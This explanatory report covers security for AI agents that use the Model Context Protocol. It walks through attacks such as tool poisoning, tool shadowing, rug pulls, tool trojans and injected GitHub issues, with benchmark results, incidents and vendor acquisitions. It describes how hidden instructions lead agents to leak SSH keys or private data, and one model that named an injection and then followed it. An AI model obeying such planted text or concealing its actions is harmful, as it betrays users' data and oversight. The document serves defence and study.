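# How AI security vendors moved from filtering prompts to securing agents and their tools

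## Agents, tools and the security products sold before 2025

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool is ordinary code that reads a file, searches a mailbox, queries a database or sends a message. A chatbot without tools can only return text, but an agent can change things outside the conversation, and so can an attacker who gains influence over it.

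Most of the companies that now sell security for AI agents started with a simpler product, filters for chatbot prompts, which they sold in 2023 and 2024. During 2025 they began to sell security for agents and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, and larger security firms bought many of them. Buyers cannot easily tell from a product page how far the newer products address the newer threats and how far they are the old filters under new names.

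### The Model Context Protocol

Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a developer who wanted a model to use both Google Drive and a company database had to write a separate connection for each, and the developer of the next application had to write both again. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) traces the protocol to the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra pitched a common standard to Justin Spahr-Summers, his colleague at Anthropic. The two spent the next few months building it. Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024, with ready-made connections to Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024).

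The host is the application that runs the model and passes on its tool calls, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the agent. For each server, the host creates a small component called a client, which maintains the connection to that server. MCP servers are usually programs that people install and run on their own computers, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*. Others run remotely, on the machines of the company whose service they connect to.

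Use of MCP has grown very quickly. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of its developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, against a little over 90 million in November 2025. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so these figures are a better guide to the trend than to the number of users. MCP calls by ChatGPT users have also risen, reaching 98 times their January level in August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), though OpenAI was widening ChatGPT's support for the protocol at the time.

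The Model Context Protocol (MCP) joined the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* describes the foundation as a Linux Foundation fund co-founded by Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. It had 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). A group of Core Maintainers helps decide which proposals enter the MCP specification. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the project plans to release the next on 30 March 2027.

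### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user has connected a weather server to a chat application and asks whether to take an umbrella in New York. The application, called the host, has probably already sent the server a `tools/list` request for a list of its tools. In the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the reply lists one tool. It gives the tool's name, `get_weather`, and a tool description, which is one line of English about what the tool does. It also includes a schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the arguments the tool needs, here a city name or zip code.

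The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains that the host collects such entries from all its servers into one registry and makes them available to the model. In practice, the host places them in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next words. A host with many servers may load descriptions only when needed. The server author's description is then in the same context as the application developer's instructions and the user's question about the umbrella.

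The model then produces a tool call, a structured request to run `get_weather` with the location "New York". The model doesn't run the tool itself. The request goes to the host, which can ask the user for permission before the tool runs. Under the specification, a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, but in technical standards SHOULD marks only a recommendation, so a host that doesn't ask can still comply. Willison advised reading every such SHOULD as a MUST, the term for an obligation.

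If the call goes ahead, the host sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code and returns a result, which in the example is a short text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The host adds that text to the context, and the model either answers or makes another call. Longer chains are common, and the result of one call can shape the next. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, a request for help with preparing a meeting may lead to calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive.

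The server's author writes both the description the model uses and the code that runs, and no step in this exchange compares the two. A server may also change its tools after the user has approved the list. The specification recommends that it notify hosts of the change, but only those that have subscribed to such notices.

### Why text can take control of a model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Instructions, questions, tool descriptions and tool results all reach it as tokens in one sequence. Developers label the different parts and train models to give a developer's instructions more weight than a sentence on a web page. This makes models more likely to follow the developer's instructions, but a well-written passage elsewhere in the sequence can still override them.

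Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text, for instance by telling a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions and reveal a customer discount code. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's result. The user is then usually the victim and may never see the text. Jailbreaking is a related attack that gets a model to break its safety rules, for example to explain how to make a weapon. Attackers often combine the two, but IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as distinct techniques.

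Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that these stop the database from interpreting the input as an instruction, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent protection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, says that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data".

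TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that an NCSC official saw a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection was. This is an unproven judgement about how these models work, but the record so far fits it. Willison complained in April 2025 that two and a half years of attention to the problem had produced no convincing mitigation. The NCSC's practical advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, is to concentrate on limiting the damage.

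### The prompt filter

The typical security product of 2023 and 2024 was a filter between an application and its model that tried to catch attacks on the way in. Before a prompt reached the model, a classifier, which is a model that labels text as malicious or harmless, scored it for prompt injection and jailbreaks. If the score passed a threshold set by the customer, the filter blocked the prompt or raised an alert. The filter checked the model's answers in a similar way, mainly for leaked data. Simple pattern matching can do a good part of this check, since card numbers and many passwords for software services have a recognisable format. Customers either called the filter from their own code or routed their traffic through the vendor.

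The main specialist sellers included Lakera, Protect AI, Prompt Security, CalypsoAI, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer. Microsoft and Meta also offered their own filters, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard.

Prompt filtering suited chatbots well enough because one person typed, one model answered, and nearly all the text that mattered passed through one place where a filter could check it. Vendors had also begun to look beyond the user's prompt before agents became their main focus. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, announced in March 2024, checked documents as well as what the user typed. Applying a classifier to tool results is a fairly small extension of this, even when a vendor presents it as a new kind of product.

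Testers judge these filters by two kinds of error. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim. If testers send an agent 200 emails with injected instructions and 30 of them make it forward private data, the rate is 15%. If a filter cuts the 30 to 6, the rate falls to 3%. An email that gets past the filter but has no effect on the model counts as a failed attack. A filter with a low attack success rate can still be a poor defence, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

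The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags as malicious. A filter that flags 10 out of 1,000 harmless messages has a rate of 1%. That is tolerable for a chatbot, which would refuse one harmless message in a hundred. But an agent may take in 50 harmless pieces of text during a single task. At the same rate, and assuming independent errors, about 40% of its tasks would set off at least one false alarm. The customer can raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but more attacks then get through. The false-positive rate and the attack success rate each mean little without the other, since a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero.

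### What changes when the model can act

A successful attack on a plain chatbot produces text, such as an offensive answer, a revealed hidden instruction, or possibly private data shown to the wrong person. An attack on an agent can also make it act. Willison discusses a WhatsApp server that lets a model list a user's messages and send new ones. He asks what happens if a stranger sends the user a message that contains an instruction to forward the whole list of chats to a certain phone number. He does not report a test of this version, but the attack needs no malicious software or server. A filter on the user's prompts would not catch it because the user has typed nothing suspicious, and the harmful call is an ordinary use of a tool for sending messages.

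Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Willison considers the mixture of private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out especially dangerous. He observes that MCP tools can easily create it, but he does not blame the protocol. The same weakness appears wherever a model has tools and reads text that an outsider could have written. With MCP, the combined tools often come from developers who don't know of each other.

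Text also reaches an agent from more sources. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from a single prompt boundary to a supply chain with many parties. Tool names, descriptions and schemas enter the context and influence the model before any tool has run, and an attacker can hide instructions in them (tool poisoning). When a tool runs, its results add whatever the mailbox, website or database contains. A filter can in principle read all of this, if the vendor connects it everywhere text enters and the customer accepts the extra false alarms.

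Filtering prompts does not protect against malicious code in a tool server. A local Model Context Protocol (MCP) server runs with the same privileges as the application that starts it, which on a personal computer often include access to the user's files and saved credentials. The MCP project's security guidance gives the example of a startup command that launches a package and also uploads the user's private SSH key, a file used to log in to other machines. The theft can be complete before the model receives any text, so a classifier has no prompt to score. The guidance recommends conventional security measures. A host that offers one-click installation must show the user the exact command and get approval, and it should run the server in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and the network.

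The specification leaves much of the security work to the host's developer. Under its security list for tools, servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, while hosts only SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show users what a call is about to send, check results before they reach the model and keep logs. The author of a hostile server will ignore the mandatory rules. Outside companies can do several of the tasks recommended for hosts for a fee. The July 2026 version makes one of these tasks easier by requiring requests to remote servers to carry the tool's name in a header. This lets a gateway between agents and tools authorise calls without opening the message body, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

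Rostamzadeh and colleagues classified the defences that academics and companies had proposed or deployed according to which part of the system has to enforce them: the model provider, the host, the client, the server, the network connection or the registry from which people obtain servers. They found that protection was concentrated around the tools, with persistent gaps at the host, in the network connection and in the supply chain. They mapped defences to the attacks each is meant to address, so an attack listed as covered may still have a defence that works badly.

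## How attackers reach an agent through its tools

Researchers classify attacks on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) at different levels of detail. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 types that a malicious server can launch. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) lists 25 classes of attack, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats. Many of these attacks enter through a tool's description, results or code. Others use a server's name, its installation settings, its start-up routine, or the data and ready-made prompts it offers. *MCP-38* also includes threats such as identity spoofing and stolen access tokens. Many of these attacks do more harm when the agent has access it doesn't need. It makes sense to group the attacks by entry point, because a product can catch an attack only if it can observe where the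 attack enters.

### Instructions in a tool's description

The standard example of tool poisoning comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by Invariant Labs, a security company that Snyk bought later that year. Invariant Labs wrote an MCP server with a tool called `add` and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The tool takes two numbers and a text argument called `sidenote`, which addition doesn't need.

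The user sees almost none of this. Cursor showed the tool's name and asked for confirmation before running the call, but its dialog shortened the arguments, and even the expanded view left out the full text of `sidenote`. A user who asked for a sum sees a tool called `add` and approves it.

The model receives the whole description. Below the line about adding two numbers, a block marked as important contains instructions to read two files and pass their contents as `sidenote`, with a warning that the tool will not work otherwise. It also contains instructions not to mention the files and to talk about the mathematics of addition instead.

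One file is Cursor's MCP configuration, which often holds credentials for the user's other servers, and the other is the user's private SSH key. Cursor's agent read both files and sent the stolen data as an ordinary argument to a tool the user had approved. Invariant's example function only returns the sum, but Willison's simplified version adds a line of code that uploads the argument to an outside address.

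A malicious server on the user's computer could usually open those files without involving the model. Poisoning gives the attacker added access when the server runs remotely or in a sandbox, or when the data is in a mailbox or database that only the agent can open.

A poisoned tool doesn't have to run to affect the model, because the model has already received its description. In *Jumping the line* (2025), the security consultancy Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping" because the server can influence the model before there is any tool call to approve. Checking tool calls can't keep the description out of the model's context, but it can still block a harmful call that follows.

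### Shadowing and rug pulls

In tool shadowing, a description from one server changes how the model uses a tool from another. In its second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and a malicious server with an `add` tool. The description of `add` claimed that, for technical reasons, every email had to go to a particular address and name the real recipient in the body. The agent then sent all emails to the attacker's address, even when the user had specified someone else. The log of such an attack can contain only calls to the trusted email tool. The one visible sign is the wrong recipient, which a defender can spot only by knowing what the user asked for.

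An attacker can also imitate a trusted server. Zhao, Liu and colleagues give the example of a malicious server named `official-paypal-server` alongside the genuine `paypal-mcp-server`. The model can judge them only by their names and descriptions, so it may choose the wrong one.

In a rug pull, an attacker changes a tool after the user has approved it. Willison recounts Invariant's demonstration with WhatsApp, in which a malicious server first offered a harmless "fact of the day" tool. The server later replaced the tool's description with instructions to redirect the user's outgoing messages to the attacker's number and attach earlier message history. The instructions also included putting a long run of spaces before the stolen text, which pushed it off the edge of Cursor's confirmation window, where the scrollbar was hidden by default.

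Willison thinks this attack can be prevented, though he doesn't say this of prompt injection in general. The host can show the user the description at the start and alert them if it changes. To detect a change, the host only needs to store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and compare it with a new hash each time the server sends its tool list. Shaikh and Montaruli inspected the code of 11 frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and found none that made this comparison.

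A fingerprint of a tool's description does not cover the code behind it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues point out that some installation instructions make the host fetch the newest version of a package at every start. A user may therefore inspect one version and run another the next day.

### Instructions in a tool's results

An attacker can also reach an agent whose servers are all trustworthy. For *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), Invariant Labs connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server. The GitHub account had a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and Invariant posted one containing instructions for the agent.

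The user then asked Claude to look at the open issues. The agent read the malicious one, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Invariant had set up the repositories for the demonstration, so the leak harmed no outsiders.

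Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each call by default, but Invariant noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. GitHub could not fix the weakness by patching its server, because the agent had used each tool as intended. The attack is visible in the order of the agent's actions. It read a stranger's text, then private data, and then wrote to a public place. Invariant proposed a rule that limits the agent to one repository per session, which would stop this leak however the attacker worded the issue. Invariant also reported that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed the attack, but it gave no figures and was selling an alternative.

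That August, GitHub (2025) introduced scanning for credentials in MCP tool calls that involve public repositories. This helps prevent the theft of access tokens. But the scan would probably have missed the data in Invariant's demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad has no fixed format.

### Harmful code behind an honest description

A tool trojan has an accurate description and normal output, but its code secretly does harm. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tool that has the same name, description, and input and output format as a harmless original, and returns the same output for every input. Each time it runs, it also performs a hidden action, such as copying data to the attacker or exploring the local network. According to *MalTool* (2026), the harmful part can be a small addition to a program that otherwise does its job.

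An attacker can publish a clone of a popular server, take over a maintainer's account, or tamper with a package the server depends on. These are old software supply chain attacks. With MCP, the agent calls the infected program repeatedly during normal work and may pass it private data each time.

When a tool's code is malicious but its description and results are not, better training against prompt injection does not help, because the model picks a suitable tool and gets a correct answer. A classifier that reads the description and results does not help either. A defender has to examine the code or watch what the program does when it runs. Yuan and colleagues monitor network traffic, which can reveal stolen data leaving the machine but not a tool that deletes local files. If the server runs on someone else's computer, the customer cannot observe its code or its other connections, and can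 only control what the agent sends to it.

### Agents with more access than the task needs

In the GitHub demonstration, the user asked about one public repository, but the agent's connection also gave it access to the private ones. Local servers can have too much access as well. A container normally isolates a program from the rest of the computer, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues wrote installation settings that ran a server in a container with access to the computer's entire file system. None of the hosts they tested rejected their dangerous settings.

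Excess access can also come from combining tools that are harmless on their own. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can search social media, read local files and send email. A user asks for recent posts on a topic, and one post contains instructions to read a configuration file and email it to the attacker. The agent has a tool for each step, and the attacker doesn't need to know exactly which tools are installed. The team examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers and found 1,062 that attackers could use in such chains. Those tools were on 370 of the servers (27.2%). These figures don't show that anyone has carried out such an attack.

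In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) restates his warning about data theft as a test with three conditions: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data out. If any one is missing, the theft fails, because the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to receive the data.

This advice is hard to follow. A tool that reads and sends email meets all three conditions on its own, since anyone can send the user a message. The ways data can leave are also easy to overlook. If the agent loads an image from a web address that contains the stolen text, the owner of that address receives the text. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the route the data takes out. They can't do this for users who combine tools from several sources.

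The three conditions describe only data theft. An injected instruction to delete a folder or approve a payment can do serious damage without any private data leaving the system.

### Attack success on 2025 models

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. It contains 1,348 malicious test cases based on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Language models helped write the cases, and people then checked them. In each case, the model received one server's genuine tools, a harmless user request, and an extra tool with a poisoned description, written to make the model misuse a genuine tool. An attack counted as successful if the model produced the harmful call, whether or not any data would have reached an attacker.

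Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b, a fairly small Alibaba model, with its reasoning mode turned off, to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases, and attacks on it still succeeded 34.3% of the time. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model ignored the malicious instruction, with no sign that it had recognised a threat.

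The most effective attacks altered a tool call that the user wanted, for example by changing the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that made the model call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user had asked for what the poisoned tool claimed to do, and 26.7% when the user had asked for something else. Stronger models were often more vulnerable, apparently because they follow instructions more thoroughly. Turning on Qwen3-8b's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%.

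Wang and colleagues also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older test of injection through tool results, and put them in tool descriptions, where almost none worked. Text in a tool result arrives just before the model's next step, but a description sits among many others, and the attacker has to specify in it when the model should act and give a plausible reason. A classifier trained on malicious tool results may therefore miss a poisoned description.

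Zhao, Liu and colleagues built a malicious server for each of their 12 attack types, and their main results cover ten of those types. They tested the attacks on ten pairings of host and model. The hosts were Claude Desktop, Cursor and a simple application made with the open-source toolkit fast-agent, and the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The team ran each attack 15 times on every pairing that supported it.

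Six attack types succeeded in every trial. Five don't depend on persuading the model. One of these uses dangerous launch settings, and the other four put harmful code in the server's start-up routine, its tools, the data it offers, or its ready-made prompts. These five always succeeded because the hosts did not check the settings or the code. The sixth type puts malicious content in a tool's results, which every model passed on to the user.

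Poisoned descriptions succeeded in 89.3% of trials on average, but GPT-4o followed them in every trial on one host, fast-agent, and in none on another, Cursor. When the researchers replaced fast-agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a host gives its model, with Cursor's, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%, or one success in 15.

A system prompt is a very easy defence to add, but this one did not protect other models. On Cursor itself, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 followed the poisoned description in every trial, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 93.3% of trials. Fifteen trials are also too few to show that an attack's success rate is low, because an attack with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 15 about one time in five.

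### Measurements on newer models

These results describe models that their developers have since replaced. Even recent papers can report results for older models. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), for example, reports attack success rates of nearly 100% for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, tested 18 models in July 2026. They ran 45 attack scenarios on each model through 11 frameworks and through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. Most scenarios used poisoned descriptions. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the tools run. They planted a secret in a file and set up a server to act as the attacker's and record whatever reached it.

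The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, with very large differences between models:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The 2025 finding that stronger models are more vulnerable does not hold for the newest Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 cases, citing the poisoned description. But newer models are not always safer. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Large 2 to 43.7% for Large 3. Recognising an attack also does not always stop a model from following it. In four of the ten cases where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it called the text a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction.

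The low rates may understate the risk from a real attacker, who can keep rewriting the text until it works. The researchers gave all models the same scenarios, based on published techniques, so some models may have met similar attacks in training. The 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 excludes cases in which the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output. A customer would benefit from that filter too, but it isn't evidence of the model's own resistance.

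The researchers confirmed that the secret reached their server in only 12.1% of the successful attacks. The other attacks were not necessarily harmless, because in about half of all successes the model sent its call to a dummy tool on the malicious server, which recorded the request but made no outside connection.

The framework mattered much less than the model. Nine of the 12 configurations had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and no framework checked tool descriptions for malicious instructions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's developer kit considered protection against rug pulls the host's job, LangChain replied that its library was not the place for validation,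 and Microsoft treated MCP servers as trusted. Customers who want descriptions checked therefore have to do it themselves or buy a product that does.

Other 2026 tests also show uneven progress. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied tools that websites offer to agents, and compared two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the five attacks that relied on misleading descriptions, three were less effective on the newer models, by 13 to 18 percentage points, and two were unchanged. Attacks on weaknesses in the protocol still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

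*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who makes about 140 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

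The cases described so far are demonstrations and tests, which discussions of MCP security often mix with real attacks. Shen and colleagues, for example, list what appears to be Invariant's GitHub demonstration as a real-world incident and attribute it to "attackers". Documented attacks exist, but they are far fewer.

The clearest case is `postmark-mcp`, a server that lets agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark's owner maintains the genuine version on GitHub. Someone else copied that code and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions of the copy contained no malicious code, according to SC Media. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the copy's developer.

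Koi Security discovered the line of code that added the extra recipient and wrote of thousands of stolen emails. The Stack reported in *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* that the package was getting about 1,500 downloads a week, but one user can account for many downloads. The developer later deleted the package from npm. This was a tool trojan that arrived as a rug pull. The emails still reached their intended recipients, and the model had no malicious instruction to follow, because the server's code added the extra recipient after the model's tool call.

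The second case did depend on deceiving the model. In August 2026, *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) described an active campaign that the company Pillar Security had found. The attackers used public pull requests on GitHub to spread an MCP server called `productivity-suite`, which offered to format and summarise text. After three tool calls, the server changed the instructions it returned, directing the agent to look for SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials and other sensitive files. A scanner that connects once and reads the tool list would receive only the harmless version. The campaign is evidence that criminals now use these methods, but it does not show how much they have stolen.

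A possible third case is less well documented. HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning*, an online article, reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the MCP server of nginx-ui, a program for managing web servers. The flaw, a conventional software vulnerability, let them bypass authentication. In March 2026, the developers released an update that fixes it.

Three cases are too few to show which method attackers prefer. Of the three, only Deadbugz relied on text that misled a model, which is the kind of attack prompt filters are meant to detect.

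### What a defender needs to observe

The table lists each entry point with the information a defender would need to notice the attack. It includes excess access because the same products often address it.

| Entry point | What the attacker does | Information the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Hides instructions for the model (tool poisoning) | The full descriptions and schemas that the model receives, before the first call |
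| Description from another server | Changes how the model uses a trusted tool (tool shadowing) | The descriptions from all connected servers, and the full arguments of each call alongside the user's request |
| Update to an approved tool | Replaces the description or code (rug pull) | A record of the approved description and code version to compare with the current ones |
| Tool result | Plants instructions in an issue, email or web page | The text and its origin, and the sequence of calls that follows, including where data goes |
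| Tool code | Adds a hidden action to a working tool (tool trojan) | The source code and the packages it depends on, or the program's file and network activity |
| Installation and start-up | Supplies a harmful command or excessive privileges | The exact command, the publisher's identity and the access that the program will receive |
| Excess access | Uses permissions or tool combinations that the task does not need | A list of the agent's tools and permissions, compared with its task |

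## Acquisitions and new product lines, 2025 to 2026

Between 2024 and September 2025, larger security companies bought at least five specialist sellers of prompt filters: Robust Intelligence, Protect AI, Prompt Security, CalypsoAI and Lakera. They also bought Aim Security and Pangea, which sold related products for controlling how companies use AI. In 2026 most of these buyers made more acquisitions, mainly of companies that specialised in agents.

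### The purchases of 2024 and 2025

Cisco, best known for network equipment, made the first deal in the table, for Robust Intelligence, in 2024. The other six followed in 2025, within five months of each other. A closing date marked "planned" is the one the companies gave when they announced the deal, and a dash means reports of the deal give no date.

| Buyer | Company bought | Announced | Closed | Price | Purpose |
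|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | 2024 | — | About $500 million (estimated) | Test AI models as part of its cloud security service |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | 28 April 2025 | 22 July 2025 | $650–700 million (reported) | Speed up work on Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | 5 August 2025 | Planned for August–October 2025 | About $250 million (reported) | Secure the use of generative AI and agents at work |
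| Cato Networks | Aim Security | September 2025 | — | $300–350 million (reported) | Add AI governance to its network security platform |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | 11 September 2025 | Planned by 30 September 2025 | $180 million (disclosed) | Add guardrails for AI models and applications |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | 16 September 2025 | — | About $260 million (reported) | Secure prompts, responses and agents' communications |
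| Check Point | Lakera | 16 September 2025 | Planned for October–December 2025 | About $300 million (reported) | Protect AI systems from development to use, including agents |

F5 stated the price of CalypsoAI in its announcement and expected the acquisition to make no material difference to its revenue. The other prices are press or analyst estimates. For Protect AI, Globes' *Palo Alto Networks confirms acquisition of Protect AI* gives a range of $650–700 million, while Software Strategies Blog's *$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026) gives the widely reported figure as about $500 million. CTech's *This is our AI advantage* gives the price of Prompt Security, and SecurityWeek's *Check Point to Acquire AI Security Firm Lakera* gives the price of Lakera. The Wall Street Journal reported the price of Pangea, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend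 their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025).

The figures and purposes given for the Cisco and Cato deals come from *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, published in autumn 2025 by Forrester, a research firm for technology buyers. Forrester counted eight vendors that had spent "upwards of $2.0 billion" in 18 months. The eighth deal on its list was Tenable's purchase of Apex Security for about $105 million. The listed prices add up to roughly $2.5–2.6 billion, so $2.0 billion is a conservative figure. The list leaves out Snyk's purchase of Invariant Labs, which was already working on agents.

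Four of the eight deals date from September 2025 and together cost a little over $1 billion. CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* described a flurry of such purchases that month. The advisory firm Momentum Cyber, cited by Software Strategies Blog, counted $96 billion of cybersecurity acquisitions in 2025. The deals on Forrester's list, excluding Cisco's 2024 purchase, come to about 2% of that.

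### Prompts and agents in the announcements

Nearly every buyer mentioned agents, but a company can easily add the word to a press release. The counts below therefore compare mentions of agents with mentions of prompts and of employees' use of AI. They exclude company names and the standard company descriptions at the end of each release.

| Announcement | Agents or "agentic" | Prompts | Employees' use of AI |
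|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks on Protect AI, April 2025 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Palo Alto Networks on closing the deal, July 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SentinelOne on Prompt Security, press release | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| SentinelOne on Prompt Security, blog post | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| F5 on CalypsoAI, September 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

SentinelOne's press release has "Agent Security" in its headline and mentions agents almost twice as often as prompts. But most of the references to agents are in the headline, the opening and the executives' quotations. The list of five things customers would get mentions prompts three times and agents once. The "tools" in the release are mostly applications that employees use, such as ChatGPT. Only one item, a gateway that intercepts traffic between AI applications and MCP servers, concerns the tools that agents call.

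SentinelOne's blog post *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity* describes the product in more detail and focuses more on prompts. Most of the post is about discovering which AI services employees use, recording what they type and removing sensitive data. The MCP gateway was a real product for agents, but it comes last in the list of features and was a small part of what SentinelOne advertised.

F5 promised protection against prompt injection and jailbreaks, checks for leaked data, and central records of AI use. It named agents as part of the systems that companies have to defend, but described no protection specific to them. Palo Alto Networks (2025) also listed agents among the things that large organisations were building, and "AI agent security" among the things its Prisma AIRS platform would cover. When it reported in July that the deal had closed, Palo Alto Networks (2025) again included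 agents as one item in each of two such lists.

Prisma AIRS had features for agents when it launched on 28 April 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it could detect attacks on the applications an agent uses, such as an attempt to make a programming agent add malicious code to a GitHub repository. Palo Alto Networks announced its purchase of Protect AI the same day but did not complete it until July, so it was developing protection for agents before it owned Protect AI.

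Press coverage varied as much as the announcements. On the day of the Lakera deal, SecurityWeek called Lakera a specialist in security for agentic AI applications. SiliconANGLE said its main product protects AI applications from malicious prompts and has features similar to Pangea's. Pangea's software monitored which AI services employees used and scanned what they typed. Both descriptions of Lakera can be accurate, since a filter that reads prompts can also read text before it reaches an agent.

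Forrester gave a one-line purpose for each of the eight deals it listed, and only Lakera's mentions agents. It advised security chiefs that generative AI was "today's problem" and that agentic AI was "just around the corner". Word counts are a crude measure, and companies write announcements for investors as well as customers, but the evidence is consistent. Although vendors included agents in their sales pitches from April 2025, the products acquired that year mainly filtered prompts and controlled employees' use of AI.

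### Agents as the main reason in 2026

The emphasis shifted to agents a year after the Protect AI announcement, which had mentioned them as one item in a list. On 30 April 2026, Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced that it would buy Portkey, which makes a gateway for AI traffic, and described the product as a way to manage and protect autonomous agents. When the deal closed on 29 May, Palo Alto Networks (2026) said it had bought Portkey because customers were moving from "simple chatbots" to agents that take action.

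Several buyers wanted technology for managing agents' identities, the accounts and credentials that agents use to log in to other systems. SailPoint, which sells software that controls employees' access to applications, launched a version for agents called Agentic Fabric in March 2026. On 15 June it announced that it was buying Entro, whose software lists a company's agents, finds insecurely stored credentials and raises an alert when an agent behaves unusually. The companies did not disclose the price, but CTech reported that it was about $200 million (cited in Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*).

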